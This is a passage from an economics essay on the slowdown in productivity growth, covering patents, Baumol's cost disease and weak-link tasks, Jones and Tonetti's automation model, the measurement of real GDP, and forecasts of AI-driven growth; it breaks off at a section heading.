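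The two accounts can be compared most directly on the second step, from patents to growth. Research spending rose 2.9-fold over the period, so patents per year rose roughly fourfold. The annual increase in TFP barely changed, so the economy now gains only about a quarter as much TFP per patent. Yet Fort and colleagues report that the link between patents and growth has not weakened. Firms whose patent stock grew by 10 percentage points more had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker in 1977–82, and 3.7 points more in 2012–17.

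These results are compatible because Fort and colleagues relate percentage growth in sales to percentage growth in patents. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 more to grow its stock by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100. The link can therefore hold steady, or even strengthen, while each additional patent adds less to growth. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research raises the number of new patents without necessarily raising the growth rate of the stock, but they reply that the growth rate of the national stock did rise over the period. That would be surprising if a growing stock were steadily crowding out new ideas. The rise is fair evidence against a shortage of patentable ideas, but it makes the small gain in TFP per patent harder to explain, unless patents have become a worse measure of ideas.

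Fort and colleagues then divided the sales growth of patenting firms into a part that patents predict, a part that employment predicts, and a remainder. The table shows the sums of their five-year growth rates, in percentage points.

| | Total sales growth | Predicted from patents | Predicted from employment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1997 | 45 | 8 | 21 | 18 |
| 1997–2017 | 25 | 11 | 6 | 8 |

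(The parts do not always add up to the total because of rounding.)

The contribution from patents rose slightly while total growth fell by almost half. Most of the fall came from slower hiring, which lowers sales without necessarily lowering productivity. The unexplained part of growth fell by 10 points, but the earlier figure is inflated because the census of the finance industry began in 1992, which added to measured growth in 1987–92. In the estimates for sales per worker, which are closer to productivity, the unexplained part rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about where it began, rather than falling steadily over the forty years.

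Several things could have lowered the remainder. Asterisk cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity within firms grew as fast as before but that less productive firms gained market share. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute the decline to lagging firms' failure to catch up with leaders. If these explanations are right, growth slowed for reasons unrelated to how advanced technology had become.

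But a feedback from technology could still be part of the remainder. In the model of Fort and colleagues, the remainder also contains the effect of the national stock of ideas on every firm's output, so it will fall if another idea adds less when a firm can already draw on many. Weaker competition could explain part of the recent slowdown, but not most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured over seventy years. That fall began in the 1930s, while the change Akcigit and Ates describe began around 1980.

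Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas. Their value varies widely, firms keep many inventions secret, and changes in law or business strategy can increase the number of patents without any new discovery. Citations and breakthrough patents help account for quality, but Fort and colleagues could follow them only to 2011. Asterisk reports that an earlier version of the study found a fall in the stock-market value of the average patent. Asterisk takes this to mean that markets reward good technology less than before, but an equally simple explanation is that the average patent now covers a smaller advance.

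How much of the slowdown comes from each of the two steps matters for AI, because AI researchers would act directly only on the first. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where one of Fort's co-authors works, argues that even millions of artificial geniuses might not bring a boom if something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back. It lists slow diffusion between firms, fewer start-ups as the labour force grows more slowly, and lobbying by established companies as possible obstacles. Tasks that improve slowly could be another.

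In 2012–17, growth in patenting firms' patent stocks predicted about 2 percentage points of sales growth over five years, or 0.4 points a year. If AI tripled the growth rate of those stocks and the relationship held, the contribution would be roughly 1.2 points a year. That would be a large gain by recent standards but far from explosive growth. The true effect could be much larger, because this estimate includes only what a firm gains from its own patents, and the most useful ideas spread to many other firms. It could also be smaller if AI makes patent applications easy to write, because the number of patents could then triple while the number of useful ideas grew much less.

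## Tasks that improve slowly

Growth can also slow while research remains as productive as ever, as the economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s. When some goods become much cheaper to produce than others, people may spend a smaller share of their income on the cheaper goods. Total growth then depends increasingly on the goods whose production hardly improves.

Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in one third of the economy, such as electronics, and by 1% a year in the rest, such as nursing. If each part counts in proportion to its share of spending, as in official statistics, total productivity growth starts at 4%. Electronics also gets about 8% cheaper each year relative to nursing. The effect on spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which purchases of one good rise relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If σ is 1/2, people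 buy only about 4% more electronics relative to nursing each year, so the share of spending on electronics shrinks. If σ is 1, the share stays the same, and if σ is 2, it grows.

| σ | Electronics' share of spending after 20 years | Total growth at first | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 18% | 4% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 73% | 4% | 7.6% | 9.8% |

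Overall growth slows only if σ is below 1. It then falls towards 1%, the rate in nursing, even though growth hasn't slowed in either part of the economy. Someone who saw only the total would see growth fall as productivity rose, and might wrongly conclude that ideas were getting harder to find.

This mechanism explains little of the American slowdown, at least through consumer spending. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, compared prices and spending for 89 categories of consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose some of their share of spending, as they would if σ were below 1. But the shifts were small and lowered consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, whereas TFP growth on the additive path has fallen by about 1.6 points since 1947. Digital goods and services were a partial exception, since their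 combined share of spending rose while their prices fell steadily.

### A ceiling on the gain from automation

The same logic applies to the tasks that go into producing a single good. Free architectural drawings would make a house somewhat cheaper, but someone would still have to lay the bricks. Economists call tasks like bricklaying "weak links" when they improve slowly and other tasks can't easily replace them.

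With σ at 1/2, the arithmetic is simple. Let X be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and R the output of the remaining ones. Both start at 1, and the first group accounts for a third of spending. Total output Y is then given by

1/Y = (1/3)/X + (2/3)/R

Y also starts at 1. If the first group becomes infinitely productive, (1/3)/X drops to zero, which leaves 1/Y = 2/3 and Y = 1.5, so output rises by only 50%. A tenfold increase in X is enough to raise output by 43%. By then the first group's share of spending has fallen from 33% to under 5%, so further improvements add little to output.

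For other values, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the formula

output after / output before = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of spending on the tasks that become infinitely productive. The table also shows how much the change would add to yearly growth, at a σ of 1/2, if it took 10 or 20 years.

| Share of spending, s | Output if σ = ½ | Added growth over 10 years | Added growth over 20 years | Output if σ = 0.3 |
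|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 4.1% a year | 2.0% a year | 1.2 times |
| Half | 2 times | 7.2% a year | 3.5% a year | 1.3 times |
| Nine tenths | 10 times | 26% a year | 12% a year | 2.7 times |

In every case the extra growth ends once the change is complete. If AI took over nine tenths of the economy in ten years, growth could approach 30% a year, but afterwards it would fall back to the rate at which the last tenth improves. Charles Jones also applies this reasoning to software, which makes up about 2% of the economy. At a σ of 1/2, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. The blog Conversable Economist (2026), summarising one of his essays, puts the gain from replacing half of all inputs at 19%. With a σ of 0.3, the formula gives 19% for replacing a third of inputs and 35% for replacing half.

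These ceilings assume that the output of the remaining tasks, R, does not change. If AI did a third of all tasks for free, the people and equipment that used to do them could move to the other two thirds. If they all moved and were as productive there as in their old jobs, R would rise by half, and total output would be 2.25 times its starting level instead of 1.5 times. The exponent in the formula would become 1/(1−σ), so at a σ of 1/2 the gain would be fourfold when s is a half and a hundredfold when s is nine tenths. A hundredfold rise over 20 years is growth of 26% a year. An accountant would not quickly become a good electrician, so the true gain is somewhere between the results of the two calculations, both of which are finite.

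The ceiling also depends on whether σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because Gechert and colleagues' review of many studies found about that value for the elasticity between capital and labour. Other estimates they cite range from 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates should be upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to cheaper capital by giving more tasks to machines. From earlier evidence, Nordhaus put the elasticity between capital and labour close to 1. He put the elasticity between information technology and other inputs above 1, though perhaps not for computer equipment since 2000.

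The share of income that computers earn for their owners suggests that the lower values of σ are more accurate. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of the private business sector's income in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful. But the rise in the 1990s is a warning that a technology's share can grow even if σ is low, while firms are still finding new uses for it.

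### Machines and people since 1950

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much of past growth came from giving tasks to machines. They assume that firms do each task with either people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and that both can get better at it over time. Their data cover American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers and electronics, motor vehicles, retail trade, and software publishing. They split TFP growth into two parts:

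TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share · gap

Baseline growth is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus any general improvement that helps both people and machines. The gap is how much faster machines improve than people. For private business, baseline growth is −0.1% a year and the gap is 3.6%, so the total is −0.1% + 0.35 · 3.6%, or about 1.2% a year.

The gap can't be observed directly, so it has to be inferred from the speed of automation. Machines are estimated to have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. People could then concentrate on fewer tasks, which at a σ of 0.3 makes labour more productive by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. The actual rise, after an adjustment for labour's share of income, was 2.3%. Concentrating on fewer tasks therefore accounts for the whole rise without people getting better at individual tasks, so TFP growth must have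 come from better machines. (The official data already exclude gains from education.) The gap ranges from 3.2 percentage points a year in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

Giving a task to a machine brings no gain at first, because a firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti therefore estimate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had done only the tasks they were already doing in 1950. In private business, capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero instead of 42%, and at least 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would have disappeared. Spending would have moved away from the machines as they got cheaper, which is Baumol's mechanism applied to tasks. If no new tasks had been automated after 1987, the loss would have ranged from 20% of TFP growth in computers to 57%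 in motor vehicles.

The figures of 3 points and 87% come from the March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. In their January draft, they put the gap at 5 points a year or more and found that freezing automation would have removed essentially all TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

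The results are uncertain partly because Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. For private business, the estimated share rose from about 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and improvements in people or in general methods could account for nearly all TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times, which will show how consistent the answers are but not whether they are right. The loss from freezing automation also depends on σ, rising from 57% at a σ of 0.1 to 134% at 0.5. Growth plausibly depended on machines spreading to new tasks, but the 87% figure is no more reliable than a language model's estimates of how people worked in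 1950.

If the account is right, growth can slow because machines spread to new tasks more slowly, even if the machines keep improving and research is no harder than before. The estimated rate of automation in private business has fallen slightly since 2000. That is consistent with the slowdown in TFP, but the estimates are too rough to tell how much of the slowdown is due to slower automation.

### What the same model predicts for AI

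For their projections, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation raises output, the economy spends part of the extra output on research, and new ideas make further automation worthwhile. They also set φ to −2, close to the estimate of Bloom and colleagues, so each advance makes the next one much harder. Weak links and increasingly difficult research both hold back growth in the model. Growth still accelerates, but how quickly depends on how fast machines improve.

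| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between machines and people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start, around 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | growth explodes, but only after 75 years or more | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
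| If people always keep 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |

In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth, down from 19% in the January draft. Whether machines ever take over the last tasks makes no visible difference for 75 years. The eventual growth rate of 0.5% is how fast Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their own tasks, a figure they chose by introspection.

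The slower scenario would still bring very fast growth in the end if the last human tasks disappeared gradually. Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to research in one number, Φ. Long-run growth per person is

Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. Φ is 0.95 in the slower scenario, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year. If Φ were 0.9 it would reach only 9%, and above 1 it explodes. In the computer scenario Φ is about 2. These values depend on ChatGPT's estimates as well. Halving the rate of automation would lower Φ in the slower scenario to roughly 0.57 and long-run growth to about 1.3%. The model is therefore more useful for the next few decades than for the distant future.

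In the computer scenario, growth was supposed to be above 4% from around 2020, but this has not happened. American output growth was still close to its historical average in mid-2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). The scenario could still describe a later acceleration.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Growth could look normal for a long time before such an acceleration, so Nordhaus looked for earlier signs. In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises towards 100%. Growth passes 20% a year when the share reaches about 80%, and after about 70 years it exceeds the range of his chart. If the elasticity were below 1, labour would limit growth despite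 the same technical progress.

He used this model to derive a set of tests for American data. The study first circulated in 2015 and appeared in a journal as Nordhaus (2021). The table gives the results from the January 2017 revision, alongside the Stanford lab's verdicts from July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Result in 2017 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Not tested, because good estimates are scarce |
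| Productivity growth rising | No | No |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | Not tested, because the ratio could fall |
| Information technology a rising share of capital | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Fast productivity growth that statistics miss | No | Not tested, because good data are scarce |

Four of the six tests were negative or ambiguous in 2017, and Nordhaus considered the two positive ones weak. Capital's share had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would not reach 80% until about 2100, give or take twenty years. Nordhaus called this exercise primitive, and it is a crude forecast because it assumes a constant rate for a process that is supposed to speed up.

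The Stanford lab now follows twelve series, including interest rates and electricity generation. It calls the evidence of a transformation mild if a series is above the 80th percentile of what its earlier behaviour would predict, and strong if it is above the 95th. In July 2026, six series showed no evidence, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives the counts for May as seven, three and two. About one series in five would be above the 80th percentile by chance, or two or three out of twelve. The six above it in July are more than that, but several of the series measure related things and are likely to rise together.

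The two strong signals are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock. Both continue trends much older than today's AI, which count as evidence under this method because recent values are compared with the level in 2010. Productivity growth, which matters most here, shows no break. The Federal Reserve (2026) reviewed such indicators in July and likewise saw limited signs of a broad transformation in output and labour data, although financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI.

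Capital's share of income is also a poor predictor of faster growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. In their central case, the share stays near 37% while growth accelerates, because automation raises it and falling machine costs lower it by about as much, so a steady share would not rule out an acceleration. A rising share would not prove that an acceleration was coming, either.

### Whether the slow tasks stay slow

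All these ceilings assume a fixed set of tasks that machines cannot do, an assumption that AI optimists reject. If AI made a third of all tasks free, firms would try to use it for the rest, as they did with earlier machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the difference between economists' and optimists' forecasts to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts that machines will take over human work sooner than they assume, raising growth to at least 30% by 2040. When the reply appeared, Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% in 2040, up from nearly 10% in the March version.

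If machines can do everything, labour no longer limits growth. Suppose a dollar of equipment produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy invests 20% of its output, and 5% of equipment wears out each year. The stock of equipment then grows by 0.2 · 40% − 5%, or 3% a year, and output can grow at the same rate even if the number of workers never rises. If better technology doubles what each dollar of equipment produces, the stock grows by 11% a year. After a second doubling, it grows by 27% a year.

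The last human task therefore matters far more than the ones before it. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and removing the last pilot makes it infinite. The computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon overlooked this in 1965, when he predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can do but that productivity growth would not speed up much. Nordhaus argues that if computers did become that capable, Simon's prediction about growth would probably be wrong.

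Those who think weak links limit growth doubt that the last tasks will be automated soon. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti think people may still be calming patients with dementia at night or rewiring old buildings for decades. New kinds of work could also replace the old, as they have in the past. Nordhaus argues that sufficiently intelligent machines would take over new tasks faster than people could invent them, though he calls this highly speculative.

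Much of this disagreement is about speed, and the model of Jones and Tonetti can express it as a number. When capital's share of income is steady and general productivity is constant,

growth of output per person = 0.5% + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At a σ of 0.3, growth of 30% requires an x of about 21%. Even at a σ of 1/2 it requires about 15%. The historical figures are 1.7% for private business and 4.2% for computers and electronics, the fastest sector. At 21% a year, the share of tasks left to people would halve about every three years. So weak links do not make explosive growth impossible, but automation would have to be about twelve times as fast as it has been since 1950. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the work of Jones and Tonetti with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which a singularity is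 possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Even without human labour, some weak links would remain, because AI cannot create more land or minerals. Nordhaus thinks economies can get around such limits by using resources more efficiently. The energy computers use per calculation, for example, has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the 1940s. Even without such gains, output could grow a lot before scarce resources stopped it. If they earned 5% of income and everything else became free, output could rise by at most 20-fold at a σ of 1/2, or 3.6-fold at 0.3.

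## What real GDP can and cannot record

All these limits, and all the evidence that growth slows as productivity rises, are stated in terms of real GDP. An economy makes haircuts, software and steel, and statisticians can add them up only by using prices. The growth rate therefore depends on which prices they use, and so does TFP, because economists calculate it from real GDP.

### How statisticians add up different products

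The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) illustrates how it measures real GDP growth with an example in *Estimating Methods* (2023). People buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10 in the first year, then 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20 in the second. At first-year prices, the value of the fruit rises from $5 to $6, or 20%. At second-year prices, it rises from $8.50 to $9, or 6%. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives growth of 12.7%.

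It repeats this for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together, which is called chaining. Over short periods, the result is close to

growth of real GDP = sum over all products of (share of spending · growth in quantity)

Until 1996, BEA used the prices of a single base year instead. That overstated growth after the base year, because products that had since become cheap still counted at their old, high prices.

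The choice matters most when one product improves a great deal. Suppose people at first spend half their money on computing and half on haircuts. Over 20 years, the quantity of computing rises 100-fold at a steady rate, while the number of haircuts stays the same. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is again 1/2, so computing's share of spending shrinks.

| | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
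|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of computing | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Computing's share of spending | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Real GDP, chained | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Real GDP at the starting prices | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

Computing improves equally fast in both decades, but chained growth falls from 6.2% a year in the first to 0.9% in the second. Measured at the starting prices, growth rises from 19% to 25%. Few economists would prefer those prices, because using them means valuing the hundredth unit of computing as highly as the first.

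*What do GDP growth curves really mean*, a post by John Wentworth on the forum LessWrong, argues that real GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because statisticians would value output at the prices that followed the jump. In the post's example, real GDP rises by a total of only 1% at those prices. But a reader pointed out that chaining in effect makes every year a base year. With chaining, the early gains in computing are valued at the high prices of the time, so real GDP in the example almost doubles.

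### Trammell's argument about new products

Spending shares also depend on which products exist. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that real GDP growth is therefore a poor guide to which of two possible technological futures would be better. He still accepts that people are usually better off in countries and decades with higher GDP.

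Chained GDP measures a definite quantity only if everyone has the same tastes and people buy the same mix of products however rich they are. In that case, the order in which products improve doesn't affect the final level of chained GDP. But rich people spend a smaller share of their money on food than poor people, so the order matters. Trammell also assumes that there is a limit to how much enjoyment people can get from any one product in a day.

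In his simplest example, food is the only product, and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people shift their spending to music, and real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. They have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music too, yet real GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented the quartet. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses a similar example to show that this gap in real GDP can become arbitrarily large.

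This resembles Baumol's mechanism, but new products can hold back measured growth even when machines can do every task.

Trammell's most extreme example has an endless series of products, each of which eventually becomes free. By the time a product is free, people have shifted their spending to products that are still scarce. He compares this to books: anyone can open unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books. Every product in the model has its own singularity, yet real GDP grows at a constant rate.

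If the whole series of products in the example arrived 100 times as fast, real GDP growth would also be 100 times as high, because the same changes would take a hundredth of the time. The example therefore does not show that faster technology would leave GDP growth unchanged. For that to happen, AI would have to change which products people get as well as how soon they get them.

Trammell gives two reasons why new products might improve slowly and hold down real GDP growth. If researchers create many more products, they have less time to improve each one. And where firms learn by producing, they may improve a new product slowly while they still make little of it. If the output of existing products doubled every year but they made up only 1% of spending, and the output of new products grew by 1% a year, real GDP would grow by only about 2% a year. But new products could instead improve faster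 than old ones and raise growth. The outcome depends on what people would want after 25 years of 30% growth, when output would be about 700 times today's, and nobody has evidence about that.

Anson Ho, who has worked with Trammell at Epoch AI, introduced the essay by saying that technology could in principle accelerate by many orders of magnitude with little change in real GDP growth. Trammell's central forecast for a fully automated economy, however, is growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's. His reasoning is that some octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year and that machines that build machines should be able to do at least as well. He is very uncertain, and the middle half of his estimates for peak growth runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times.

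He also sees a one in three chance that a more familiar bottleneck, something in fixed supply such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. He gives only a one in six chance to a fully automated economy that grows slowly, whatever the cause. Together, these give even odds that growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate. That median is still high by ordinary standards, close to Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth.

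### What this means for the feedback exponent

New products also complicate the meaning of φ. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2023) imagines an economy that invents one new medicine each period. A medicine costs 2 when it is new and 1 in the next period, after which it has eradicated its disease and nobody needs it. The economy always makes one dose of the newest medicine and one of the previous one. At current prices, each period's output is worth 3 and the previous period's is worth 2, so real GDP grows by 50% every period, although the economy never makes more than two doses.

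When the same number of medicines is invented in every period, φ is 0 if technology is measured by the number ever invented, but 1 if it is measured by real GDP. So the roughly constant TFP increments that Jones and colleagues found in America don't show that ideas have arrived at a constant rate.

### How better products enter the accounts

For most products, statisticians know how much people spent but not how much they bought. They estimate the quantity by dividing spending by a price index, so if the index overstates inflation by one percentage point, estimated growth is about one point too low.

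The simplest way to build a price index is to follow the price of the same model over time, but this works badly when models change quickly. For some products, statisticians therefore use a method called hedonic adjustment. They estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or speed, and remove the part of any price change that comes from changes in those features. The official price index for computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018, so someone who spent the same amount in both years counts as having bought four times as much computing. As Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) explains, the fall does not mean that buyers paid three quarters less for a computer.

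Entirely new products are harder to handle, because they have no earlier price. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the US consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, so the index missed the fall of around 80% in their prices before then.

When a new producer's product replaces an old one, statisticians also have to guess how the quality-adjusted price changed. They often assume it changed as much as the prices of surviving products. *Missing Growth in European countries* (Bergeaud, 2017) illustrates the resulting error. Suppose 80% of products rise in price by 4%, another 10% improve so much that their adjusted prices fall by 6%, and new producers replace the last 10% with products that are better by the same amount. True inflation is 2%. Statisticians who ignore the last group and average the others get 2.9%, so if true growth is 2%, they report only 1.1%.

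AI poses the same problem, since what a dollar of AI can do has improved much faster than spending on AI has grown. But better price indexes for AI would add less to GDP than one might expect, because when a firm buys AI to make something else, GDP counts only the final product. Adjusting the price of that AI for quality would mainly move measured productivity from the firm that uses it to the firm that sells it.

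### Whether measurement error explains the slowdown

Errors like these can explain a slowdown only if they have grown. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, 2019) estimate that official statistics missed about half a percentage point of American growth a year between 1983 and 2013 because they mismeasured the gains from new products replacing old ones. The error did not grow much after 2005, so it does not explain the sharp slowdown since then.

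Even a constant error would affect the estimate of φ, however. If true TFP growth was half a percentage point above the additive path throughout the 75 years after the war, it fell from 3% to 1.4% while the level of TFP rose 4.2-fold, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.45 instead of 0. This is only a rough guide, because it extends a 30-year estimate to the whole post-war period. But it suggests that the evidence for a slowdown is more robust than the evidence that TFP followed an exact straight line. The error would need to have grown by about 1.6 percentage points to remove the slowdown.

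The most detailed study of the slowdown after 2004 found that growing measurement error did not explain it. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, corrected the figures for computers, software, internet access and several other things. Their corrections made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger and hardly changed the slowdown in TFP, which was about 1.25 percentage points. The price indexes for some kinds of information technology had become less accurate, but the United States made far less of this equipment than before, so the errors had less effect on GDP.

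Free services such as internet search don't change this result much. Byrne and colleagues treat most of the value of these services as something people produce for themselves in their spare time, like a game of football in the park, and GDP excludes such production by definition. The exclusion makes GDP a worse measure of well-being, but it is not evidence that firms' productivity grew faster than reported.

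The slowdown was also clear in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, including manufacturing and retail trade. The share of hard-to-measure industries rose by about 10 percentage points between 1987 and 2013. Measured TFP barely grew in those industries, while it grew by about 2% a year in the others. Even if the true rate was 2% in both groups, the shift toward hard-to-measure industries would have increased the growth missing from the statistics by only 0.2 percentage points a year. Syverson shows in *Challenges to mismeasurement explanations for the U.S. productivity slowdown* that productivity growth slowed in dozens of countries, and that it did not slow more in those that made or used more information technology.

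Measurement error is a more plausible explanation for the 1970s, because Zvi Griliches found that the slowdown after 1973 was concentrated in poorly measured industries. But Nordhaus, in *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown*, concludes that the slowdown survived three decades of scrutiny and data revisions, and finds that it was centred on energy-intensive industries. NBER's *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005) lists pipelines, car repair, and oil and gas extraction as the worst affected. Nordhaus's explanation, the oil shocks, also weakens the case for a feedback from technology, because the shocks had nothing to do with how advanced technology had become.

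The return on new ideas may look small partly because price indexes are poor. In *Quality Adjustment in Industry Deflators Strengthens Estimated Innovation-Productivity Relationships*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) find that official figures understate productivity growth in manufacturing, most of all in computers and electronics. Correcting this roughly doubles the estimated effect of innovation on an industry's later productivity growth.

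Measures that go beyond GDP also show no hidden acceleration. Trammell and Jones infer well-being from interest rates and from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, which should reflect the value of new products. In one baseline estimate, lifetime well-being has risen sevenfold since 1940, but all of the gain came before 1980. The results are very sensitive to the assumed interest rate, since changing it by one percentage point changes the growth of well-being by one percentage point a year.

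Measurement error could matter more during the current AI boom. Firms that adopt new technology spend a lot on things the accounts do not count as output, so their productivity looks lower than it is until the spending pays off. *Editors' Overview* (2026), in the *International Productivity Monitor*, reports estimates that this may lower measured American TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year early in a boom. Correcting an error that large would raise the 0.07% growth that Luck reports for the year to early 2026 to about 1.7%. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, Epoch AI estimates that the accounts also miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. This lowers measured GDP growth by about 0.3 points, and the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Both errors could delay evidence of an AI boom, but neither explains why growth was slower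 after the 1970s than before.

### Forecasts of GDP and forecasts of capabilities

GDP growth can therefore slow while technical progress stays steady or even speeds up, and machines' capabilities could grow explosively without GDP doing the same. Forecasts about AI are easier to compare when it is clear whether they are about GDP or about what machines can do.

| Forecast | What it concerns |
|---|---|
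| Davidson: world output could grow by 30% a year | GDP |
| Jones and Tonetti: growth slowly accelerates as machines take over more tasks | GDP |
| Trammell: even odds that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate | GDP |
| Trammell: limits on dividing up research may slow an "intelligence explosion" | Capabilities |

The last forecast comes from a July 2026 report in which Trammell examines how fast AI could improve if millions of AI researchers worked on it, and whether they could divide and coordinate the work. Tests of what AI systems can do would provide more direct evidence on these questions than the national accounts do.

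Forecasters can agree about AI's capabilities and still disagree about its effect on GDP. Charles Jones calculates, as an illustration, that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19%, even though it would require an enormous advance in AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) likewise predicts modest effects on growth for years without ruling out rapid progress in AI. A decade of 2% GDP growth would be strong evidence against a forecast of 30% growth within that decade, but much weaker evidence against a forecast that AI would be doing most research by then.

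## Whether faster AI research would overcome the slowdown

If AI does come to do most research, the effect on output would depend on β, the rate at which advances make the next ones harder. It would also depend on how the research is funded and whether people are still needed to produce goods.

### A single tenfold jump

Take an economy where technology grows by 1% a year. AI then multiplies the amount of new technology per year by ten, once, and research effort stays at its new level. If A is 1 at the time of the jump, the research equation gives

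A^β = 1 + 0.1 · β · t

growth rate of A = 10% / A^β

where t is the number of years since the jump. Growth is back at 1% when A^β reaches 10, which takes 90/β years. Under additive growth β is 1, so it takes 90 years, and technology is then ten times as advanced. With a β of 3.1, the estimate of Bloom and colleagues, it takes 29 years, and technology has only about doubled.

| Years after the jump | Growth of A, β = 1 | Level of A, β = 1 | Growth of A, β = 3.1 | Level of A, β = 3.1 |
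|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 1.5 | 3.9% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 5% | 2 | 2.4% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 3 | 1.4% | 1.9 |
| 30 | 2.5% | 4 | 1.0% | 2.1 |
| 90 | 1.0% | 10 | 0.3% | 3.0 |

Without AI, growth would also have fallen, from 1% to about 0.5% over the same 90 or 29 years, because research effort is constant in this example. In the long run, the growth rates with and without the jump converge, but the level of technology ends up higher with the jump, by a factor of 10 if β is 1 and 2.1 if β is 3.1.

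Output growth would fall short of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth even in the first years. TFP growth of 10% would lead to output growth of about 15% once firms had added equipment, but TFP growth would already be falling by then.

For technology to keep growing by 10% a year, research effort would have to grow by 10% a year if β is 1 and by 31% if β is 3.1 (with λ at 1). The number of human researchers has never grown that fast for long, but the number of AI researchers might. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years. A fixed budget would then buy roughly 30% more computing each year, enough to keep technology growing by nearly 10% a year even if β is 3.1.

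So a large β does not rule out fast growth if research input grows quickly enough. But this calculation assumes that AI can do every part of research and that computing keeps getting cheaper at the same pace. Keeping up that pace has taken more and more researchers.

### When output pays for the research

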